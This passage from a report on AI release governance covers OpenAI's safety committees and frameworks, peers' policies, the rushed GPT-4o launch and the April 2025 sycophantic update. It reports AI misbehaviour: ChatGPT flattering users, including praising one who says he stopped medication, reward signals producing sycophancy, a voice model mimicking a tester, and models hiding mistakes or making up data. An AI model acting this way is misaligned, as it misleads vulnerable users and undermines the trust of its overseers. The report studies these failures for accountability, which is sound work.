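The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions, some of which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett expected the nonprofit's safety committee to have a "pretty active role," including the right to control safety procedures and halt model releases, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Under the terms agreed with the states, the committee can require more safeguards or stop a release even when a model is within the published risk thresholds, so on paper it could hold back a model because users might come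 to depend on it.

The directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders, when they make safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the restructuring, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions that the two states won. Within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit had to have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who did not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Most of the directors can still sit on both boards, so the same people may oversee both safety for the nonprofit and growth for the company.

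A bigger limitation is that OpenAI promised to brief the SSC on major model releases, but many changes that can harm users, such as a new tone, memory feature or voice, come between those releases. Microsoft's test in India had already shown that a body with the power to approve releases can learn of one too late. There is no known public example of the SSC stopping a consumer feature because of user harm.

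### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation", OpenAI (2026) wrote. The new framework sets a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

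The new document covers four risks. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability, with examples, for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It lists the fourth risk, harmful manipulation, under "Risk tiers" but defines no tiers for it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. Because OpenAI has defined no failing score, a model cannot fail on manipulation before launch. The definition of manipulation is also mostly about influence operations, election interference and other organised campaigns, so it would be a poor fit for a companion app that talks one unhappy person out of seeing her friends.

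OpenAI divides responsibility by territory. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the models in the EU, where its own board oversees systemic risk. For more detail on who decides on a release, OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, so the chief executive still has the final say within management. The legal department oversees changes to the document, and material changes go to the SSC and the Irish board.

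These written rules now have some legal force. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California law, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and the disputed safeguards did not apply. The group replied that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before releasing the model, according to Fortune (2026). Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the law sets a very low floor, requiring a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and describe it honestly. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but perhaps also a reason to promise less, since a company cannot break a rule about emotional dependence if it has never published one.

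### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before OpenAI had a framework, and OpenAI acknowledged that its two reports parallel Anthropic's. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies on regular Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned improvements. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, elects some of its directors. Version 3.0 dropped an earlier promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic now makes no commitment to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

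Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. A governance council must find the safety case adequate before general release. The February 2025 version named several councils at Google DeepMind or Google that might do this, so outsiders couldn't tell which one would make a given decision. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the company added a level for harmful manipulation. This level applies to models that could systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause harm on a severe scale, which again leaves out most of the ways a chatbot can harm an individual user.

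Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Research and product teams assess the remaining risk, with other specialists as needed, and a leadership team approves the release or asks for more work. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 covers malicious use and loss of control. Some of its targets are unusually concrete, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also limits how often the model can lie in a public honesty test, which xAI treats as a sign that it could lose control of a model.

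| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board; its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model release | System cards with test results and the reasons for release |
| Anthropic | Staff who assess risks and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | Risk Reports, safety roadmaps and system cards |
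| Google DeepMind | Safety and model teams | A governance council | Google's senior management | Model cards and framework reports |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with specialist reviewers | A leadership team | No separate body named in the framework | The framework and reports on some models |
| xAI | Staff responsible for each risk | Management | No separate body named in the framework | The framework and model cards |

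Any company's board can overrule its chief executive, so the legal difference between the third and fourth columns is smaller than it seems. The SSC is unusual because public officials negotiated its power to halt a release. At all five companies, management or its appointees make the first decision.

### What the thresholds leave out

The main criticism of these frameworks is that they bind companies only on catastrophic risk and leave most user harm to ordinary product review. OpenAI's criteria support this criticism, because the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

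If a chatbot with 800 million users, about as many as ChatGPT had each week in late 2025, contributed to one grave injury a year for every 200,000 users, the total would be 4,000 a year, enough to reach OpenAI's bar for severe harm. But the injuries would build up slowly, in separate homes, and the company could in principle fix the product, so the risk would probably fail the last criterion. The risk would also be hard to measure, for the same reasons that emotional harm is hard to detect in an A/B test. Scattered injuries also wouldn't count as the single incident described in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

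OpenAI says it deliberately set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that the rest of its safety work covers lesser harms. That is a reasonable argument for separating the two, since a committee that had to consider both pandemics and emotionally clingy AI voices might do neither well. But OpenAI could have set up a second committee for user harm, with its own reports and a named person to make the decision, and it has published nothing that detailed.

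#### Persuasion

Persuasion was once the tracked category closest to user harm. The 2023 framework set its Critical threshold at a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, arguing that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the risks needed solutions across society. OpenAI said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also promised to keep studying models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being.

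The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that some persuasion risks need a response from society, but thought no such response could cope with a model at the old Critical level. He also cited an evaluation by OpenAI's o3 model that recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category, which would have meant further study without a threshold.

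His objection is strong for extreme persuasion, but the old category would have done little to protect the users discussed here. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion Medium in 2024, and its rules then allowed the release of Medium models. The tests measured whether a model could change people's opinions, so a chatbot that agreed with everything its users already believed might have scored low. The flattering ChatGPT update went out later in April 2025, and the old framework would probably have let it through. But by dropping the category, OpenAI lost a reason to put some measure of psychological influence in front of the SAG at every major launch.

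#### How consumer features get reviewed

Features that fall below the thresholds go through the looser process described at the start of this report. OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update for the Paris AI summit that its platform safety teams write the usage policies, monitor behaviour after release and pass what they learn to its upstream safety teams. The nearest equivalents elsewhere are Anthropic's Safeguards team, Google's category scores and Microsoft's Sensitive Uses reviews. xAI has published much less about how it reviews companions and other consumer features than about weapons. None of these companies has said publicly what score on emotional dependence would stop a launch.

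In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. For years, human reviewers had examined new features for risks to privacy, to minors and of spreading harmful content, and a feature could not go out to billions of users until they approved it. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements that the team itself would confirm it had met before launch. Human review would still be possible but would no longer be the default. According to the documents, Meta was considering automation even for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

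Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex issues. This could improve safety if the cases are sorted well, because reviewers would spend less time on button changes and more on products like a companion aimed at teenagers. But the sorting relies on a questionnaire answered by the people who want to launch the product, and they may not know which of their answers matter. Zvika Krieger, who led responsible innovation at Meta until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. A designer who thinks of a flirtatious character as entertainment may, in good faith, leave the box for risks to minors blank, and then no reviewer sees the product.

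### Should safety staff have a veto?

One remedy is to let safety staff stop a launch themselves. The argument is that the executives who decide answer for growth and revenue, and their advisers depend on them for appointments and promotion. Deng and colleagues found the effects of these incentives across their 161 studies. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila interviewed 25 people working on AI ethics, many of them at large technology companies. These workers struggled to get attention in organisations built around launches and numerical targets, and those who pressed their concerns took a personal risk. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships on which their influence depended.

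Other industries have tried giving safety staff more independence. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised NASA not to fly in the cold. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers reversed the advice. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, later testified that the engineers had found themselves trying to prove the booster would fail, when normally they had to show it was safe. Brundage made much the same complaint about OpenAI's burden of proof. After NASA lost a second shuttle in 2003, the investigators recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and all waivers of them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

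Boeing's experience suggests that formal authority is not enough without that independence. Some Boeing employees certified parts of aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator and had the power to refuse, but Boeing paid them. In a 2016 company survey, later published by congressional investigators, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

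The case against a veto is also about incentives. A safety group is blamed when a harmful product is released and hardly ever when a useful one is held back, so it has reason to refuse too often. Suppose a company plans 200 launches, ten of which would do serious harm. Reviewers who catch 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly object to 10% of the others will block eight bad launches and 19 good ones. Some of those 19 may contain safety fixes, and users are left with the older, worse version until they are released. A veto also weakens accountability, because a chief executive whose safety group can block anything may treat its silence as permission. When an executive decides, the public, the board and the courts know whom to hold responsible.

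How much those 19 mistakes matter depends on what a block does. If it ends the product for good, they are very serious. If it holds the launch for two weeks while someone looks harder, they may be worth accepting to stop eight harmful products. Clinical trials offer a middle way. An independent monitoring board reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. The drug's sponsor formally decides, but if it ignores the board, it will have to explain itself to regulators and ethics committees.

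That points to a power to pause rather than an absolute veto. A safety group whose budget doesn't depend on the product could hold a launch for a limited time, and the chief executive could lift the hold only in writing, with the reasons sent to the board. OpenAI already has part of this arrangement for its largest models, since it records the SAG's advice and the SSC can halt a release, but it has not published an equivalent for changes to ChatGPT's personality. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats traditional risk management as a useful framework for AI, but the comparison with rockets and drugs has limits. Engineers can agree that a booster seal has failed, while clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI disagreed about a quarter of the time. A group with the power to pause would have to act on similarly disputed evidence.

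### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. This reportedly happened at the end of July as part of a "streamlining" process (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). Senior staff in existing teams took over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to run the team, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

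An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. At that point the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

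The Financial Times and OpenAI both describe specialists who each handle one kind of risk, and neither claims that OpenAI stopped the work. They disagree about whether those specialists still make up a team. The Financial Times relied on its own reporting, and OpenAI relied on its knowledge of its organisation chart. OpenAI has not published that chart, so outsiders can't settle the point.

There are decent arguments for either arrangement. The Next Web criticized the change but conceded that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, and that specialists who sit beside the engineers may spot problems sooner. But specialists inside product teams share those teams' deadlines, and the shuttle investigators wanted to end that dependence. The change came after OpenAI had dissolved two earlier safety teams, superalignment and AGI readiness. Its effect on user harm is indirect,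 because Preparedness was never responsible for emotional dependence or self-harm.

The SAG and the SSC remain in the written rules, whatever happened to the team. The status of the Head of Preparedness is less clear. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists that person among those who can propose changes to it, but OpenAI's August statement did not name anyone in the role.

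## GPT-4o: the hurried launch of 2024 and the flattering update of April 2025

The Preparedness team got its first big test in the spring of 2024, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-4o, a model that could work with text, images and sound. The company's leaders had set a launch date in May. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that staff squeezed the catastrophic-risk evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests started, and one of the three sources complained that the company had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe.

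The party invitation is weak evidence that GPT-4o was dangerous, and many of the dismayed employees expected the model to pass its safety tests. They objected that the company was treating its new safety procedure as an afterthought. Their objection was reasonable, because people who have already planned a launch party are unlikely to welcome a test result that would delay the launch.

Fortune's own anonymous sources gave much the same account. According to *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), the teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. They pleaded with Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier models when safety teams asked, but this time she said the date could not change. OpenAI held its event on 13 May, the day before Google was due to present its own AI features. OpenAI denied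 that Google had dictated the timing and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful, and that it would allow more time in future. A member of the Preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed". In April he had arranged with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests, booked human evaluators in several cities and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

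The fallback is the best point in OpenAI's favour, because it let the company act on a bad result without cancelling the event. But it would work only if the bad result arrived before 13 May. One of Fortune's sources said the testing was not entirely finished or verified by then, and that OpenAI launched on a preliminary finding that the model was safe. A safety researcher later told colleagues that GPT-4o might deserve a "High" rating for persuasion, which would have barred its release under the rules of the time. OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw.

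OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published almost three months after the launch, rated persuasion borderline Medium. GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's political opinions more than professional human writing did in three of 12 comparisons, but not overall. The card doesn't describe the tests that produced the higher rating, so outsiders can't judge whether they were flawed. More time would probably have made these results more reliable, but, as noted earlier, tests of this kind were a poor guard against flattery.

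Held's promise of more time soon came into question. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model. Kahn and colleagues reported that many of Murati's teams had thought it unready and that the company overruled them. Two members of the board's safety committee defended the launch as an example of rigorous evaluation. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), the Financial Times reported on 10 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update came out, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing.

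### The voice feature waits

OpenAI also demonstrated a new voice mode at the launch event, but the GPT-4o that users received in May produced only text. The company planned to release the voice mode to a small group of paying subscribers in late June. On 25 June it announced that it needed another month to "reach our bar to launch", according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI delays advanced voice feature for ChatGPT*. 9to5Google (2024) reported that the full release would not come until the autumn.

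OpenAI gave three reasons for delaying the feature. It wanted the model to get better at detecting and refusing certain content, it was still improving the user experience, and it had to prepare its infrastructure for millions of people talking at once. Only the first reason concerns safety, and outsiders can't tell whether it alone would have caused the delay.

The system card shows that OpenAI had real safety work to finish. More than 100 outside red teamers tested GPT-4o between early March and late June, and in the last of four phases, 65 of them used the voice mode in a phone app. In one recording, the model shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI built a classifier that checks the model's voice as it speaks and cuts it off if it doesn't match an approved voice. OpenAI also blocked requests for erotic or violent speech, which it thought might be more evocative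 or harmful aloud than in writing.

Testers could record these faults, and engineers could write a filter for each. Emotional attachment was harder to deal with. In the card, OpenAI mentions that a tester told the model "This is our last day together" and calls such remarks apparently benign. The company promises to study emotional reliance further but describes no safeguard against it.

### How a thumbs-up became a reward

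Engineers usually tested many small changes to GPT-4o separately and then combined them into one update. The changes in the April 2025 update included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong.

In reinforcement learning, the score for each answer combines several signals with different weights. OpenAI has not published its weights, but an invented example shows how a new signal can weaken an old one. Suppose a user asks whether to put his savings into a café that serves only soggy cereal. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs-up signal. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has all the weight, the frank answer wins. If the thumbs-up signal gets 40% of the weight, the totals are:

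- frank: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68
- flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

Training now favours flattery, although the primary signal still scores the frank answer higher by the same margin as before. In this example, that happens once the thumbs-up signal has more than a third of the weight. Two changes that each shifted the weighting 20 points towards that signal would look harmless when engineers tested them separately, but together they would make training favour flattery.

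OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse. This explanation may be incomplete, because Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, wrote on X that the update had also launched with a system message (standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins) that had unintended effects.

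### From many candidates to HH

Engineers made many slightly different versions of the April update. They kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and tried them on users. One version, which came to be called HH inside the company, stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. How often users returned had become an important measure for the product team under Turley, who was overseeing the update.

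The table sets out the checks that OpenAI described in its post-mortem.

| Check | What it covered | Could it stop the release? | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Low scorers dropped out, but OpenAI has named no pass mark | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users | Yes | Among the best candidates |
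| Tests of hallucination and deception | False statements and misleading behaviour | Not directly; OpenAI mainly tracked the results | None published |
| Frontier-risk tests | Cyberattacks and biological weapons, for potentially frontier models | Yes, under the Preparedness Framework | None published |
| Red teaming | Known and new risks, for frontier models and risky new products | It counted in the decision, under no published rule | None published |
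| Vibe check | How the model feels to experienced staff | Only if the people deciding chose to act on it | "Felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Under no published rule | Users liked it |

OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but its wording leaves unclear whether a bad result would have blocked the update. None of its checks measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance and how models mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The company evidently considered flattery important, because its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibited sycophancy. Adler told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to release a model that "so clearly has different goals than they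 want for it".

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check. It had spent years changing that tone from cautious and robotic to warm and empathetic. One member told the reporters that the team thought HH felt off because it did too much to keep a conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language.

Some experts had misgivings about the model, but it had passed OpenAI's tests and pleased its users, and OpenAI chose to launch it. The company has never said who made the decision, which is one of the questions Georgetown Law wanted it to answer.

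### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a soggy cereal café, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Another claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

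By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system message to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Turley recalled thinking that the company needed to solve the problem quickly.

The previous version, known as GG, dated from late March. Altman conceded on X that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back any further because GG had improved the chatbot's maths, science and coding. It therefore replaced HH with GG for hundreds of millions of people, even though its chief executive considered GG too flattering as well. In its post-mortem, OpenAI described GG as having "more balanced responses", and they were more balanced than HH's.

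The decision to roll back to GG is harder to defend than the launch of HH. In April the company had mixed evidence about HH and misread it. By the time of the rollback, it knew that its tests missed sycophancy and that GG was also sycophantic, though less so than HH. In March Altman had also forwarded his lieutenants puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. There may have been a good technical reason to keep GG, such as the risk of making several changes in a hurry, but nobody outside the company knows how its leaders weighed GG's gains in science and coding against its flattery.

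### What did the testers warn about?

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, written after the rollback, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and mentioned no internal doubts. The post-mortem of 2 May disclosed that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but said sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in November that OpenAI's Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

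OpenAI based its post-mortem on its own testing records, which outsiders have not seen. It wrote the post-mortem within a week of the rollback, when memories were fresh. But the words "wasn't explicitly flagged" make its mistake look smaller, because launching despite a vague unease is easier to forgive than launching despite a warning that named the fault.

The newspaper relied on employees recalling events from months before, some of whom may have wanted to distance themselves from a bad decision. Still, three employees described the Slack channel, and people are less likely to misremember whether a channel existed than how worried they were. Its date and contents are less certain. The reporters place it before the launch decision but quote no messages from it.

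Both accounts can be true if the channel was separate from the hands-on testing. OpenAI admits that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The accounts may also differ only in wording. A tester who complains about the model's tone because it gushes over everything is also describing sycophancy, whether or not she uses the term. On that reading, OpenAI's statement is accurate, if misleading. It would be false only if a tester had named sycophancy in the formal check of HH, and no published evidence shows that one did.

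Later accounts go further than the original report. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* states that management overrode a warning about sycophancy because engagement took priority. The original report supports the existence of the warning and the importance of the metrics, but it does not show what the decision-makers had read. Their messages could settle the question. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

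### Could an A/B test have found the harm?

OpenAI wrote that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. Rare harms are also hard to detect in a small test. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users that spring, and a short calculation shows that rarity alone would not have prevented OpenAI from detecting such harms.

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that 0.07% of users show some serious sign of distress in a given week, a rate that OpenAI later estimated for possible psychosis or mania, and that an update doubles it to 0.14%. The company wants a test with a 5% significance level, which means that it would raise a false alarm only one time in 20 if the update made no difference. It also wants 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting the doubling if it is real. The number of users needed in each group is approximately

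$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

*p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates, 0.0007 and 0.0014. The *z* values, from the normal distribution, are 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. The square of their sum is about 7.85, the bracket is about 0.0021 and the denominator is 0.00000049, so *n* is about 33,600. The company would expect 24 cases in the group with the old version and 47 in the group with the new one.

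Two such groups would have made up about one in 7,400 of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time. A real test would have needed more people, because detection software makes mistakes. With the hypothetical detector described earlier, which catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, each group would have needed about 437,000 people. Both groups together would still have been less than 0.2% of weekly users.

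OpenAI could therefore have detected a doubling if someone had measured it, but nobody did. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress. Smaller increases would have been harder to detect, and a test lasting a week or two would miss harm that takes months to develop.

Using an A/B test in this way also raises an ethical problem, because it detects the harm by letting it happen. In the smaller test, about 24 extra people would show the serious sign before the company learned anything. It is better to test for the behaviour that causes the harm, which can be done without any user seeing the answers and takes far fewer trials because the behaviour is common. If GG praised bad business ideas 20% of the time and HH praised them 40% of the time, by the same formula about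 80 bad ideas put to each version would be enough to reveal the difference.

### Should experts' unease be enough to stop a launch?

In April 2025 the testers were a more independent check than the A/B test. OpenAI had trained HH partly on thumbs-up data, then judged it partly by thumbs-up data in the A/B test. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a measure of approval, even if it has become worse in other ways. The testers compared HH with the Model Spec, so they were applying a written standard as well as their own taste.

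Delaying the update would also have done fairly little harm. Users already had a working chatbot, and nobody was waiting for a personality update that OpenAI had not announced. If a bad launch does 20 times as much harm as a week's delay, the company should wait whenever the chance of a bad launch is above 5%, provided the extra week would reveal the problem. When several experienced people say that a model feels wrong, the chance is surely higher than that.

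The case against stopping the launch starts from the same proviso. An engineer can't tell from "slightly off" what to fix, and nobody can tell when the fix has worked, so it is unclear when a launch stopped for this reason could resume. Stopping would also make users wait for improvements in the update that had nothing to do with tone.

Experts can also misjudge a model's tone. The Model Behavior team had shaped the voice that HH would replace, and designers may dislike a change simply because it isn't theirs. When the less flattering GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users hated the change. A team that blocked every version it found too warm would sometimes be overriding users who had good reasons to prefer a warmer model. OpenAI has never published how often its testers' doubts proved right.

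These objections count against an indefinite veto, but they don't justify launching at once. The testers had described the fault well enough for someone to write 80 bad business ideas and compare HH with GG, which could have measured the problem within days. If the results had been reassuring, the launch would have been only slightly delayed. Unease alone is a good enough reason to delay a release until the missing test is built, but not much longer.

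### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

In its post-mortem, OpenAI went further than this and undertook to block launches on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. Its two statements together contain these main promises:

- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block it
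- add tests for sycophancy to the release process, and improve the offline evaluations and A/B tests
- give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing
- let some users try updates in an opt-in "alpha" phase
- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and let them choose among several personalities

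In July 2025 Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Most of the evidence since then also comes from OpenAI.

The company then started testing for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gives the main GPT-5 model a score of 0.052, against 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o, on a scale where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests on real traffic, a kind of signal it had lacked in April, and found it 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones than with GPT-4o. The improvement is large, although GPT-5 looks somewhat better than it otherwise would because GPT-4o was notoriously sycophantic.

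OpenAI then widened its tests to other behaviour that can hurt users. On 3 October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts, who helped it reduce unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, gave baseline scores, including some from a new set of prompts on emotional reliance. The public therefore saw these scores more than three weeks after users began talking to the updated model.

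There is less evidence that a bad result can stop a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 although the model's results on emotional reliance had slipped slightly. That may have been a reasonable decision, since the decline was small and uncertain and OpenAI's promise did not oblige it to block a launch over every decline. There is no known public case of the company holding back a ChatGPT update because its testers disliked the model's manner, though such a case might leave no trace.

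Hands-on testing can reveal odd habits in a model, as it did with GPT-5.5's frequent mentions of goblins. OpenAI had kept its promise to offer a choice of personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", had instructions to use language playfully. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, according to Gizmodo, and OpenAI was not especially concerned. By the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, some users were complaining of goblins in almost every conversation. In a post-mortem, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal that favoured answers mentioning such creatures. It removed the signal and retired the personality, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately, but the model still mentioned them more often in public use than GPT-5.4 had.

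The goblin habit harmed no one, and it would have been silly to withhold a better model over it. But it arose much as the flattery had, from a reward signal that encouraged something nobody wanted. Employees could see the habit at once in GPT-5.5, but the company had needed months to find the cause. If the habit had been harmful and less comical, OpenAI would have depended on someone taking employees' first impressions seriously.

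OpenAI has become more open about some faults. In September 2026 it disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data and set out how it would report such incidents in future, according to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026). This goes beyond its May 2025 promise in one way, as that promise was only to describe its updates. It is unclear whether an overly affectionate tone would count as an incident. There is little public evidence about whether the opt-in alpha phase became a regular part of personality updates.

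The commercial pressure that had favoured HH continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, warning that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. Four employees described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal and still care about users' long-term satisfaction, but staff who wanted to delay a popular update would again have had to argue against a growth target.

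GPT-4o outlasted the scandal by nine months. OpenAI withdrew it when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, then quickly restored it for paying subscribers after an outcry. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model for good on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (Dupré, 2026, *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*). OpenAI officials gave another reason in internal meetings, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder. They said that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and would rather move its users to safer models.

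## Meta's chatbot companions and users under 18

In early 2024, Meta released *companions*, chatbots with invented personalities that people talk to for friendship or romance. Some of its safety staff objected that Meta was building them for sexual and romantic conversation as well as companionship. Their objection was more specific than that of OpenAI's testers, who could say little more than that the April 2025 update felt wrong.

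Their objections became public through a lawsuit that began over other complaints. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023. His investigators had set up decoy accounts of children aged 14 and under and received sexually explicit images and posts, according to Poritz's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) describes how chatbots entered the case. Meta argued in October 2025 that handing over its chatbot records was "entirely infeasible" so close to the trial, but Torrez prevailed at a hearing on 7 November. His office then included some employees' emails and messages in a court filing, which became public on 26 January 2026, two weeks before opening statements.

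### What staff wrote in early 2024

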